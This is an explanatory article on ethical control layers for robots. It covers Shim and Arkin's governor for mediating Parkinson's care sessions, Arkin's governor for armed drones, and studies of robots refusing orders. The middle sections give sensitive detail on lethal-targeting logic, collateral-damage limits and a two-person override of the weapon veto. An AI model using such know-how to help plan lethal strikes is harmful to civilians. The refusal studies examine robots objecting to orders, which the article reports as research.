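# Robot control layers that detect ethical breaches and intervene

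## What an ethical control layer does

An ethical layer is a part of a robot's control software, separate from its task planning, that checks conduct against ethical rules or values and acts when it detects a breach. A breach here means that, by the conditions written into a rule, a person or the robot has broken it. Most of these layers check what the robot is about to do. Fewer check what people are doing to each other, and the main example is a design for a robot that sits in on care sessions.

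Shim and Arkin presented that design in 2015 in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*. Their robot keeps company with a person who has Parkinson's disease and that person's caregiver. Parkinson's gradually reduces control of the muscles, including those of the face, so caregivers struggle to tell what the patient feels. The relationship suffers, and the patient can lose dignity. When the robot detects an ethical breach in an exchange, it intervenes only through short spoken remarks and gestures, such as turning its head, pointing or moving its hand. The design gives it no way to restrain people or take anything from them. According to the project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, these interventions are for the more extreme situations. A second component uses only body language to address subtler problems, such as a caregiver showing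 too little empathy for a patient's embarrassment.

### From sensors to motors

Robot software runs tasks at very different speeds. Cameras, microphones, sonar and pressure pads deliver a stream of raw readings. A planner, working over seconds or minutes, turns an assignment into steps. Below the planner, fast reactions link readings almost directly to movements, such as stopping when something touches the bumper or shifting weight when the body tips. The motors come last, along with the loudspeaker if the robot talks.

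Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, reduce most existing designs to three levels. The top level generates a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The goal breaks down into tasks (follow the corridor, open the door), and each task into movements (raise the arm to the doorknob, turn the wrist). They admit that this model is rough, since some robots have little more than the bottom level, but it shows where an ethical layer can attach. In their proposal, the controller submits a goal, task or movement to the layer before carrying it out, and the layer can send back a signal that forbids or enforces it. Goals take the most work to check because the harm may lie in a later step of the plan. For example, a robot delivering a package may open a door into a person on the other side.

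Engineers call a layer in this position a governor, after the device that kept steam engines from running too fast. The word covers any ethical layer that can stop, change or start an action before the motors or the voice carry it out. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, defines the rule-based governor more narrowly, as a module that receives each plan and blocks it if it would break a rule. That definition fits a filter between planner and motors, but not Shim and Arkin's intervening governor, which takes in sights, sounds and patient records rather than plans.

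Vanderelst and Winfield favour a separate ethical layer for engineering reasons. One standard layer can serve many makes of robot, and it catches bad behaviour just before the robot executes it. Engineers can inspect the layer, and perhaps prove things about it, without having to analyse the whole controller. They can also swap one set of rules for another when the robot's surroundings or users change. Because the layer has access to all the data behind its decisions, it can produce a justification for the people present or a report after a failure. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that the same functions could be spread throughout the controller, and that brains probably handle moral decisions with the machinery they use for every other decision.

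The argument from inspection is probably the strongest of these arguments, though it supports less than it first seems to. A separate layer works only from the information it receives, so engineers can prove that a rule responds correctly to the statement "the floor is dry" without learning whether the floor is dry. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, a survey of the main systems then in existence, Dennis and Fisher (2018) openly accept this separation between reasoning and evidence. They would verify the ethical reasoning on its own and treat the accuracy of the evidence as a separate problem.

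### Machines that reason about ethics

These layers come from machine ethics, the study of how a machine itself can behave ethically. *Machine Ethics*, by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, distinguishes this from a much larger field concerned with how the developers, manufacturers and operators of robots should behave. At the time of writing, they could find only five experimental demonstrations of machine ethics, all of them robots with very limited ethics in constrained laboratory settings.

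The field takes much of its vocabulary from a scheme that the philosopher Moor published in 2006 and restated in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* in 2009. An ethical impact agent only needs to have effects that matter morally, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cockpit warning that sounds when a plane nears the ground. An explicit ethical agent works directly with ethical information. It identifies what is at stake in a variety of situations, applies general principles or rules, and finds a reasonable resolution when they conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor recommends aiming for explicit agents because robots may never become full agents and implicit agents are too modest a target.

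Dennis and Fisher, drawing on Moor, add that an explicit agent should be able to justify its choices. Moor thinks justifications are the best evidence of a robot's competence. A mismatch between its decisions and those of humans proves little, because humans often disagree about ethics. An ethical layer is well placed to provide justifications. In Shim and Arkin's governor, for example, each rule has a plain-language description and a note of its clinical source, so a designer can trace a remark by the robot to a rule, and the rule to a manual.

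It is less clear whether that makes the governor an explicit agent. When several of its rules apply at once, it follows an order of priority that an expert fixed in advance rather than working out a resolution itself. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only by degree. Winfield and colleagues call all five demonstrations certainly implicit and "arguably" explicit, and add that the distinction remains controversial. People still debate the scheme, and Czyszczoń (2025) asks what regulatory value it keeps in light of the European Union's AI Act.

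A blunter objection is that these machines are just safer robots, and that calling them ethical overstates what they do. Winfield and colleagues answer with the example of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. The act keeps the child safe, but it is also moral because the passer-by acts out of care. They concede that robots have no intentions, but argue that the designers do and that the robot embodies them. This argument supports the designers' claim to be moral more than the robot's. A moral philosopher they quote grants only that such a machine can attend to one kind of moral consideration, and the case for a control layer doesn't require more than that.

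### Blocking, stepping in and refusing

The word "override" covers three acts. One is a veto, which blocks an action the robot was about to take. The classic case is Arkin's earlier governor for armed robots, which withheld permission to fire when the use of force would break the laws of war. A veto has no effect when the robot proposes no action.

An intervention is an action that the robot starts in order to change what people are doing. By default the robot does not intervene, and the people whose conduct it would be judging never submitted a plan for approval. This raises the question of whether the robot is entitled to interfere, which a veto mostly avoids. Moor imagines a robot that is perfectly competent to choose a person's next meal. That person would still, with good reason, prefer to choose for herself.

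In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) list the conditions that must hold before a robot should accept an order. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now, given its other goals. Its social role must oblige it to obey this speaker, and the act must not violate a norm.

In a test of the idea, a Nao, a small humanoid robot, stood facing a drop. When the operator told it to walk forward, the Nao answered that it couldn't, as there was no support ahead. The operator repeated the order, and the robot objected that this was unsafe. Then the operator promised to catch it, and at the next command it walked. The robot had added "no support ahead" to its beliefs based on sonar readings, and a rule linked that belief to possible harm. The rule allowed exceptions, and the promise evidently counted as one. The published exchange does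 not test whether the operator could have kept the promise.

Some orders are safe and feasible but still wrong to carry out. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that, when a contractor asks for one more floor plank, rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The paper also describes an experiment on whether people take a robot's objections seriously. Participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of soda cans, one of which it had just built in front of them. When they chose that tower, the robot protested, and it gave in only after three repeated requests. Nearly everyone who chose it while others were still standing switched to other towers first, and roughly a third to a half ended the task before the robot gave in. So a spoken objection can change what people do even when they could get their way by insisting.

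A mistaken veto or refusal leaves something undone, which may matter a great deal to whoever needed it, while a mistaken intervention reprimands an innocent person in front of somebody else.

### Who comes up with the options

Dennis and Fisher sort layers differently, by where the options come from. A reactive layer vetoes or ranks plans that the underlying system has already proposed, while a proactive layer can propose its own. "Reactive" here does not refer to the fast reactions that keep a robot upright. Most of the systems they surveyed were reactive, although the developers of several acknowledged that this was not enough.

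The intervening governor is proactive because it generates the remark or gesture itself, and it does so only when ethical considerations prompt it. The consequence engine is harder to classify. It is a simulator inside the robot that predicts how each possible action would affect the robot and people nearby. It can pull a robot off its task to protect someone, which looks proactive. But in the later of the two versions that Dennis and Fisher examine, the ordinary controller gave the layer a short list of options to judge, so some of the ethical foresight meant for the layer must have gone into the controller. Nallur summarizes the same system as one that tells the robot what not to do.

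A layer that can initiate actions may also need to gather information first. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a home-support robot whose owner smokes. People are allowed to smoke in their own homes, so the robot might check once that the owner understands the risks and then not raise the subject again. A layer that can only block the robot's own actions could not initiate this check.

### Five steps and an invented case

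In this invented case, a woman with Parkinson's disease is sorting her weekly pills with her caregiver while a mediator robot stands by. Shim and Arkin suggested pill sorting as a task for their own trials. The woman's voice rises from its usual 60 dB to 72 dB, about four times the sound pressure, and stays there for six seconds. She says she will skip the evening dose, then stands and walks towards the door. Her record lists past falls, and the floor on her way is wet.

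A layer with only a veto has no work here unless the robot is itself about to do something. Refusal would come up only if somebody gave the robot an order, for instance to stand in the doorway. If the case calls for anything, it calls for an intervention, and the layer gets there in five steps:

1. Observe. Microphones pick up the loudness and the words, a pressure sensor in the chair registers that she is no longer sitting, and a camera may or may not pick out the water on the floor.
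2. Form evidence. Software turns readings and records into true-or-false statements. A reading of 72 dB isn't evidence yet. "Her voice has stayed above the threshold for longer than the time limit" is, and its truth depends on where somebody set the threshold and the limit. The falls come from her file, since no sensor in the room could supply them.
3. Judge. The layer tests its rules against the evidence and finds one breach, several or none.
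4. Respond. The mediator speaks, gestures or stays out of it. In other designs the response may be a veto or a refusal.
5. Record. The layer stores what happened and what it did. Shim and Arkin's version is a short-term history of past interventions and how well they worked, which keeps the robot from repeating a remark that has already failed. Vanderelst and Winfield want data that people can examine after a failure.

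Then the loop starts again with fresh readings, which now include her reaction to the robot.

Other designs carry out the same steps differently. The Nao at the edge got its evidence from sonar, while a consequence engine simulates events that haven't happened. Dennis and Fisher point out that only the governors explicitly separate forming evidence from judging it, although the other systems depend on something similar. They also found that the published case studies either formed evidence in very simple ways or supplied the facts ready-made. Supplying the facts in the pill-sorting case would skip much of the difficulty, because somebody would already have decided whether six loud seconds count as yelling and whether the wet patch is a risk to her.

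Dennis and Fisher remark that a governor sitting between patient and caregiver can take longer to reason than a system that has to prevent an accident. It has that extra time when dealing with the raised voice or an evening dose that the patient hasn't missed yet, but not when dealing with the wet floor.

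## Blocking the robot's own forbidden actions

Shim and Arkin adapted their care robot's governor from one for weapons. Arkin had built the earlier governor with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and they had a working prototype by 2009. The weapons governor enforces the laws of war and also the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders about when, where and against whom its forces may fire.

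The U.S. Army Research Office funded the project. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, reported that the grant was $300,000 over three years and that the Defense Department might never use the system. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) described the aim as an artificial "conscience" for robots that could perhaps act more humanely than people do under great stress. The team demonstrated the software in simulation and did not intend it for use in the field.

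### One proposed attack, step by step

The governor sits between the robot's controller and its weapons and checks every lethal action. Let P be the set of all responses the robot could make, and let P_unethical be the subset of lethal responses that break the rules. Any response ρ that reaches the weapons must satisfy ρ ∉ P_unethical. If the controller outputs a response in P_unethical, the governor maps it to the null response, ø, and the robot doesn't fire. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a later account by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, also lets the governor substitute an acceptable alternative.

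Suppose a drone's controller proposes to attack a group of enemy soldiers. The proposal goes first to the evidence generator, along with sensor readings, information about the target and mission data such as the borders of the kill zone (the area in which the mission allows attacks). The evidence generator turns these into true-or-false statements, for example that the target is inside the kill zone or that it is close to a medical facility. It posts them on the "blackboard", a shared store that the rest of the governor reads. The evidence generator produces new statements for each proposal, so the governor doesn't test its rules on evidence from an earlier one.

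Another component then fetches every active constraint (a prohibition or obligation in machine-readable form). Constraints from the laws of war rarely change, so they stay in long-term memory, and editing them requires special permission with two keys. Constraints from the mission's rules of engagement go into short-term memory. An interpreter matches the statements on the blackboard to the conditions in each constraint to determine which constraints are true.

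The result goes to the "lethality permitter", a gate in front of the weapons that allows or suppresses the attack. If it suppresses the attack, the drone resumes its mission. The governor also warns the operator of a possible violation and reports the responsible constraint to the planner, which can look for another way to do the job.

### What a constraint contains

The team's standard example protects cultural landmarks:

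| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A statement that forces may not attack cultural property, such as buildings for religion, art or science |
| Logical form | The robot has identified the target AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

The classification field sorts constraints into groups such as discrimination (telling combatants from civilians) and proportionality, so that the software can apply them in order. The governor doesn't use the origin or the descriptions in its reasoning; they are included to explain to a person why it allowed or blocked an attack. The "active" field switches off rules that don't apply to the current mission.

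In the last two rows of the table, the full description forbids attacking cultural property, but the logical form forbids attacking a target *near* cultural property. Somebody chose nearness as a proxy for the risk of damage, and somebody has to choose what distance counts as near. The logical form is stricter than the description in one way, because it would block a precise shot that left the building untouched. It also depends on data that identify the building as a landmark.

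### Every prohibition false, one obligation true

The interpreter treats the two types of constraint differently. For an attack to go ahead, every prohibition must be false and at least one obligation must be true. With prohibitions F₁ to Fₘ and obligations O₁ to Oₙ, the condition is

(not F₁) and … and (not Fₘ), and also (O₁ or … or Oₙ).

A single prohibition that applies blocks the attack, however many obligations favour it, so no military gain can justify a breach. Even an attack that breaks no rule is blocked unless the mission's orders call for it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan defend this second requirement in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, arguing that permission to kill is not enough. If force always traces back to an explicit order, it is easier to say who is responsible for it.

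None of this happens until the robot has identified its target with enough confidence. The perception software labels what it detects, for example as a combatant or a noncombatant, and gives each label a degree of certainty. The governor compares that certainty with a threshold set before the mission. Below the threshold, the robot may not fire, though it could move to get a better view.

The logic handles rules more cautiously than missing facts. If the evidence generator fails to produce a statement that an obligation needs, the robot does not fire. But if the generator fails to detect a cemetery, the landmark prohibition presumably stays false and the attack moves on to the next check. Model checking, in which software explores every state a program can reach, suits logic this small but would not reveal that the generator had missed the cemetery.

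### Choosing the least harmful attack

If an attack passes both tests, the damage it causes must still be proportionate to its military purpose. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches the positions from which the robot could release it. It rejects any position that breaks a prohibition, estimates casualties and damage to buildings for the rest, and keeps the position with the lowest total.

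The governor then checks that total against a limit that depends on the target's military necessity, which a person has already scored from 1 to 5. At 1, it accepts no collateral damage, while at 5 it accepts even a high level. If the harm is too great, the governor evaluates a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it vetoes the attack. The design treats civilian deaths at this stage as a quantity to keep down, whereas a breach of a prohibition rules out the attack entirely. The team made up the weapon statistics and damage limits for the demonstration.

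### Two simulated missions

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, its own software for planning and simulating robot missions. They set a simulated drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to restrain.

In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral inside the kill zone. The team based this loosely on a 2006 Associated Press report that the military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The evidence included statements that the drone had identified the target and that the target was in the kill zone and near a cultural landmark. This triggered the landmark prohibition, and the governor suppressed the attack. The outcome seems right, although it depended on a rule about property. None of the published examples of evidence from this scenario concerns civilian mourners.

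In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition ruled out an attack as such, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys applied. The governor rejected release positions from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged either building. It eventually found one that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. It permitted the attack because the simulated limits allowed for those deaths, given the target's military necessity.

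The demonstrations show that the rules and the search work as intended when the facts are correct, but not how often a real drone would get the facts wrong. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that their research assumes accurate target identification, which was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. A test of the whole system would have needed to include errors such as a hospital missing from the map or a farmer the software mistook for a fighter.

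A companion component, the ethical adaptor, responds to some mistakes after they happen. It compares the damage the governor predicted with the damage the robot or friendly forces later observe. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the adaptor raises a number called "guilt", which cannot fall during the mission. As guilt rises, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them, until people have reviewed what happened. In one simulation, a drone bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties, and ground forces then found two dead noncombatants.

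The team stress that "guilt" is only a variable and that the robot feels nothing. Their formula scales guilt by the importance of the mission, so the same deaths can add less guilt when the military stakes are higher. The adaptor needs an accurate count of the dead, which the robot's perception system must also provide.

### Who answers for the robot, and who can overrule it

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan built a "responsibility advisor" to ensure that someone knowingly accepts responsibility before a mission begins. The operator enters their name, military ID and date of last training, and the software checks whether they have authority to proceed. The operator then chooses a mission that a commander has already approved. The advisor shows each obligation to use force, one at a time, in plain language and with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept each one. It then shows any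 prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

The published test of the advisor covered only two scenarios, one of them the funeral. An experimenter played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared in both. Later experiments would have to test whether real operators would read the screens or make different decisions because of them.

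Philosophers had already questioned whether anyone could fairly carry this responsibility. Sparrow argued that blaming the commanding officer for an autonomous robot's war crime would be unjust to both the officer and the victims. Arkin and colleagues reply that the problem can be solved if people explicitly accept responsibility at every stage, including those who write the rules and those who translate them into code. They also keep neural networks and similar learning methods out of the ethical components so that people can inspect what the governor relies on. This helps with errors in the rules, but is less help to an operator who has accepted every rule on the screen and then sends out a drone that misidentifies a bus.

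The same paper describes how a person could override the governor. The operator can stop an attack immediately by withdrawing permission to fire, as with an emergency stop. Forcing an attack that the governor has vetoed requires separate coded authorization from two people, ideally the operator and a superior. The screen lists and explains every constraint that the attack would violate, and the operator must check off each one. The software then reports the override to higher authorities. From that point, the robot counts as an extension of the human soldier, who takes full responsibility.

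The override is a logical "exclusive or", which flips the governor's setting from "fire" to "do not fire" or the reverse. Taken literally, this is dangerous. Suppose an operator cancels an attack, and the governor then changes its own setting to "do not fire" because the target has moved close to a hospital. If the override is still on, it turns that setting into "fire". The requirement for two people would presumably prevent this, but separate controls for stopping an attack and permitting one would be safer.

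Arkin and colleagues are unsure whether the option to force an attack should exist. Following the political theorist Michael Walzer, they defend it for use in an imminent catastrophe, but then suggest that leaving it out may be wiser, since the system could then err only by not firing. Public opinion may lean the same way. In the survey from the first year of the Army project, 59% of respondents said that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an unethical order, though the typical respondent was a young, educated man who already liked robots.

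### Can anyone write the law of war as code?

The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense to tell who is a civilian, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who isn't a combatant. Programmers can't turn either into a recognition routine, least of all for wars where fighters wear no uniform. The governor's logic assumes that the robot has already identified its target correctly, but that identification is the hard judgment. Someone who sees a man holding a shovel beside a road at night has to decide whether he is burying a bomb or clearing a ditch, and once that is decided, the governor has little law left to apply.

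The range of situations is another problem. A 2019 article from Scientists for Global Responsibility warned that the moral problems a robot could face among civilians "could approach the infinite". It also raised the concern that the military would use the promise of an artificial conscience to quiet opposition to weapons that weren't ready.

In *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), Weng asked Arkin how his team had turned the law into code. Arkin answered that they had never tried to encode all of it, only the rules relevant to a narrow task, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper. He would restrict these robots to intense fighting between states and keep them out of counterinsurgency. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that a robot could face infinitely many situations, and in some settings, such as submarine warfare, there may be no civilian targets to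 confuse with military ones. But clearing a building is a strange example of an easy case, since families may be inside.

Arkin's broader reply is that robots should be judged against human soldiers, not perfection. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites an Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants. Fewer than half of the soldiers (47%) and of the Marines (38%) thought that noncombatants deserved dignified, respectful treatment. He argues that a robot wouldn't be angry or afraid, could combine information from more sensors than a person can follow, and could wait when unsure because it needn't protect itself.

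The figures are a good reason to want something better than the average soldier, but they aren't evidence that robots would be better. Arkin calls better-than-human conduct a hypothesis, and his list of "daunting problems" includes translating the law and telling combatants from noncombatants. The most persuasive advantage he claims for robots is probably the ability to wait, because it doesn't require the robot to recognize everyone correctly. It does require the robot's certainty scores to be low when the robot is likely to be wrong.

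Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because they would lack the human qualities that hold people back from killing civilians. Sharkey, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, wanted to prohibit lethal targeting by free-ranging robots and blamed some of the enthusiasm for them on misunderstandings about what AI can do. Heller (2023) objects that such critiques assume soldiers perceive the world accurately and understand it rationally. Better sensors would not settle the dispute, since *Robots and respect* bases its case for prohibition on what respect for people requires, while conceding that the theoretical foundations are weaker than some critics have claimed.

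Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, criticizes the idea of a governor itself. He argues that the comparison with a steam engine hides a conflict of interest for the people who design and operate the robot. An engine's owner has every reason to keep it within its limits, but an army also wants to win. In Arkin's design, the people who want the target destroyed also score its military necessity, set the certainty threshold and write the obligations. The two-key rule protects the coded laws of war from a single careless or impatient person, but not from an institution that wants looser settings. Matthias also objects that the design lumps together laws, just-war principles, rules of engagement and moral rules, and leaves no room for conscience and dissent.

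Some of these objections are weaker outside warfare. When Arkin's laboratory adapted the design for patient care, it replaced the constraints with if-then rules and took its standards from occupational-therapy guides instead of the law of war. The design still depended on perception, and Arkin told Weng that the hard part in care is recognizing when someone's dignity, particularly the patient's, is under threat.

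## Detecting a possible breach between two people

No sensor measures dignity, so Shim and Arkin picked six situations that they thought a robot could detect and that clinical manuals treat as signs of trouble. They left subtler signals, such as a change of nuance in a sentence, for when the technology improves. Software checks twelve true-or-false statements, two for each situation, using data from the microphones, seat sensor, camera and patient records.

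### Six detectors

| Situation | What must be true | What the design leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yelling | The patient's voice is over a loudness threshold AND has stayed there too long | The margin in decibels and the time limit |
| Foul language | A sentence contains foul words AND the number of foul utterances is over a threshold | The number |
| Interruption | The patient's speech overlaps the caregiver's AND is more than an "uh-huh" | Nothing, as the rule has no threshold |
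| Silence | The patient's voice is under a loudness threshold AND has stayed there too long | The loudness and the time limit |
| Leaving the seat | The pad detects nobody AND the absence has lasted too long | The time limit |
| Risk | The patient may be in danger OR the caregiver may be | The list of dangers |

People differ in how loudly they talk, so the yelling detector first measures the patient's average loudness, α, over the opening minutes of the session. It counts the patient's voice as too loud when it exceeds α by more than a fixed margin, τ_voiceDB, and as yelling if it stays that loud for longer than τ_yellingTime. Shim and Arkin planned to set both values by experiment. They also named thresholds for foul language, silence and absence, but gave neither values nor a method for finding them.

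In the pill-sorting case, the woman's voice stayed 12 dB above its usual level for six seconds. With a margin of 10 dB, this counts as yelling if the limit is five seconds, but not if it is eight.

A personal baseline makes sense for a disease that often weakens the voice, but the opening minutes are a bad time to measure it. Shim and Arkin note that patients tend to hold back when therapy begins. If a patient mumbles through the greetings and then relaxes, her α will be low and the detector may mistake her normal conversation for yelling. If she arrives upset, the detector may miss real yelling later.

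To find foul language, the software has to transcribe the patient's speech and then search the transcript for offensive words. One method that Shim and Arkin cite comes from research on protecting teenagers on social media, where people type. An older person's slurred speech is harder to process than typed text. The rule also has no time limit, so a few mild swear words spread over an hour could together count as a breach.

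An interruption means that the patient starts talking before the caregiver has finished. The software ignores backchannels (short signals of attention such as "uh-huh" or "I see"). The plain-language description of the rule refers to a patient who interrupts "excessively", but the logic sets no minimum number or length of interruptions, so one overlap is enough to trigger the rule. Two people who know each other well probably talk over each other often without minding.

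The silence detector treats a voice below its threshold as silence, which could make a soft-spoken patient seem withdrawn. A patient may also be silent because she is counting tablets. Shim and Arkin suggest using posture and gaze to confirm withdrawal, but Parkinson's affects both.

The seat sensor needs its time limit because it can briefly stop detecting a patient who shifts her weight. After that limit, the sensor gives the same reading whether the patient has stormed out or gone to the bathroom.

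Risk is the vaguest of the six. Setting up the system includes reviewing the patient's medical history and her doctor's instructions, and encoding dangers such as past emergencies. During the session, the software compares the current situation with this list. Shim and Arkin don't explain how the software would get from a camera image to the statement that the patient is walking towards a wet floor. The dangers they describe come from the patient's file, so it is also unclear how the software would detect a risk to the caregiver.

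Apart from the safety check, every detector checks for bad behaviour or withdrawal by the patient, so a caregiver who shouts, swears or talks over the patient does not trigger any detector. *Intervening Ethical Governor* nevertheless describes a robot that observes whether either person has crossed a boundary. Engineers could easily run the yelling detector on the caregiver's microphone as well.

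### Why a masked face misleads

The loss of facial expression in Parkinson's is known as facial masking. The lips go slack or press together, and the person seems to stare. According to *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, by Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, observers tend to see the person as cold, apathetic or incompetent, regardless of what the person feels. Even a happy smile can look fake because the skin around the eyes doesn't crinkle. Health professionals make these mistakes too. When a patient's face is masked, observers' impressions of the patient's social attributes match the patient's test results less closely.

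People with Parkinson's can report their own feelings accurately, but listeners often discount what they say because their faces don't match it. First impressions tend to last. A practitioner who thinks a patient is apathetic notices whatever fits that impression and may interview her differently, which can make her withdraw. In one study that Arkin and colleagues cite, patients were more engaged and seemed less hopeless when interviewers asked what had been satisfying in the past week than when they asked what had been difficult.

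A camera pointed at the patient's face gives the robot the same misleading evidence that the caregiver has. The patient's words are a more promising source of evidence. Patients in that line of research used more negative language when they discussed frustrating activities, but their nonverbal behaviour didn't change significantly.

### Shame minus empathy

The robot's second component, the ethical adaptor, is meant to compensate for what the patient's face no longer shows. The weapons version scored the robot's own "guilt". *Towards a Robot Computational Model to Preserve Dignity in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2015) proposes a version that scores the patient's shame and the caregiver's empathy and treats a large gap between them as a threat to dignity. This version calculates both scores only during an "empathetic opportunity", an exchange in which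 the patient feels shame and the caregiver has a chance to respond.

They planned to adapt the formula for guilt. For person i in exchange j, the strength of the emotion is

a_j × (Σ_k σ_k β_jk + τ − θ_i).

Here β_jk is how strongly component k of the exchange provokes the emotion, and σ_k is the weight of that component. Each person has a threshold, θ_i, which experts would set with the help of a short personality test. The term τ is a constant, and a_j is a scaling factor for the exchange.

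The adaptor then subtracts empathy from shame and adds the result to a running total. Suppose three exchanges produce shame scores of 6, 4 and 5 and empathy scores of 5, 1 and 2. The total goes from 1 to 4 to 7, so if the upper bound is 6, the robot acts after the third exchange. The total also has a lower bound, because a caregiver can show too much empathy.

Small, steady errors add up in a running total. If the software overestimates shame by one point per exchange, a caregiver with perfect empathy will still cross that bound at the seventh exchange. The design also counts some failures twice. When a patient expresses shame and the caregiver shows no empathy, the empathy score is zero and one component of the shame score also rises.

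To estimate shame, Pettinati and Arkin would count words from a list that a researcher compiled while studying marital quarrels, such as "tense", "deserted" and "helpless". They would also measure physical signs, including how much of the time the patient looks away, changes in her heart rate, and how far her tremor has worsened since just before the session. But all of these signs can have other causes. She may look away because the pill box is on the table. Parkinson's itself can disturb heart rate and sweating, and the research linking heart rate and skin readings to emotions used healthy people. Tremor often returns as a dose of medication wears off.

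Empathy should be easier to detect because the caregiver's face isn't masked. The proposed classifier would use facial expression, tone of voice, gaze and posture. Stock phrases such as "How awful" would score low, and naming the patient's feeling ("You seem upset") would score high. Because this measures the display of empathy, a caregiver could learn to say "You seem upset" on cue, while a quiet husband who fetches his wife a glass of water might score very low.

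In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, Arkin lists sensors for blood pressure and skin response alongside a much simpler instrument, a paddle that the user operates to send a signal directly. Because people with Parkinson's can report their feelings accurately, the paddle may be the best sensor on the list. But people often hide shame, and someone who wants to withdraw from a conversation may not want to tell a robot.

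The 2015 proposal left the weights, constants and bounds to later studies. Subtracting empathy from shame also only makes sense if one point of each represents the same amount, a more basic problem that the proposal didn't solve.

### A test on arguing students

The later design is coarser. *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018) defines six problem states, each either present or absent. One is a caregiver who is inattentive or aggressive, and another is a patient who is withdrawn or hostile. The other four cover each person's failure to express feelings clearly or to respond to the other's feelings. Unlike the governor's detectors, this scheme monitors the caregiver as closely as the patient.

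Pettinati and Arkin (2019) tested detectors for the first two states on recordings of students at Georgia Tech. Each of the 28 students in the analysis spent 15 minutes arguing about a law that allowed concealed guns on campus. The opponent was a confederate, a member of the research team who posed as another participant and always took the opposite side. To imitate the imbalance between caregiver and patient, the experimenters gave one of the two the power to present the pair's final argument. A robot in the room only fidgeted.

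The software used a lapel microphone and a webcam to measure how loudly and quickly the student spoke, how fragmented the speech was, and whether the student's head faced the confederate. It flagged a state when several of these measures indicated it. Two people rated the same recordings.

When the software flagged withdrawal or hostility in a lower-power student, it was right 42% of the time, and it found 38.5% of the cases the raters had identified. When it flagged inattention or aggression in a higher-power student, it was right 51.6% of the time but found only 21.1% of the cases.

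The software may have detected withdrawal and hostility no better than chance. In a broader rating, the raters saw some kind of weakness in about 40% of the lower-power students' segments. If withdrawal and hostility were that common, the software flagged about 35% of the segments without them, compared with 38.5% of the segments with them. But they are only one form of weakness, so they may have been rarer, in which case the software did somewhat better. It also did well in some individual cases. In the one discussion where the raters agreed that the student was never withdrawn or hostile, it flagged nothing.

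Human judgment was itself not a very reliable standard. The raters' agreement on these two states was 0.53 and 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison used only labels on which they agreed, so the software was presumably not tested on the most doubtful segments.

Some errors came from the equipment. The student's microphone sometimes picked up the confederate's voice and registered it as quiet speech by the student, which would be a serious fault in a governor that has to identify who interrupted whom. The webcam also had a poor view of some students' faces. Other errors came from the students' behaviour. Excited students spoke loudly and quickly, while others dismissed the confederate's views in a monotone. Pettinati and Arkin also doubt that loudness alone can reveal this kind of conflict. They make this point about other researchers' robotic lamp,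 which shivered when arguing couples raised their voices.

Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2019, which should make it easier to detect foul language and perhaps interruptions. Better transcripts won't help tell excitement from anger, although using a language model to assess the whole exchange might. The students were about 21 on average and had no facial masking, so older people with Parkinson's would probably be harder to read.

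Pettinati and Arkin concluded that the robot should begin with positive interventions, without assuming how anyone feels, and should wait for several detections before trying to bring out an emotion.

### Rare breaches and false alarms

The confederate's job was to provoke conflict, and the raters saw weakness or alienation in nearly half of the segments. Most care sessions are presumably calmer, and when breaches are rarer, most of the alarms from a detector that works well during conflict can be false.

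Suppose a hypothetical hour of care is divided into 600 six-second windows, two of which contain a real breach. If the governor detects 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other windows, it would on average catch 1.8 breaches (0.9 × 2) and raise about 6 false alarms (0.01 × 598), so only about 23% of its alarms would be correct. These assumed rates are optimistic given the results with students.

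In general, if b is the share of windows with a breach, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

When breaches are rare, the false-alarm rate f matters much more than the detection rate d. Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 23% to 25%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 75%. The 1% false-alarm rate must also apply to the governor as a whole. If each of the six detectors had its own 1% rate and they erred independently, about 35 windows an hour would contain a false alarm.

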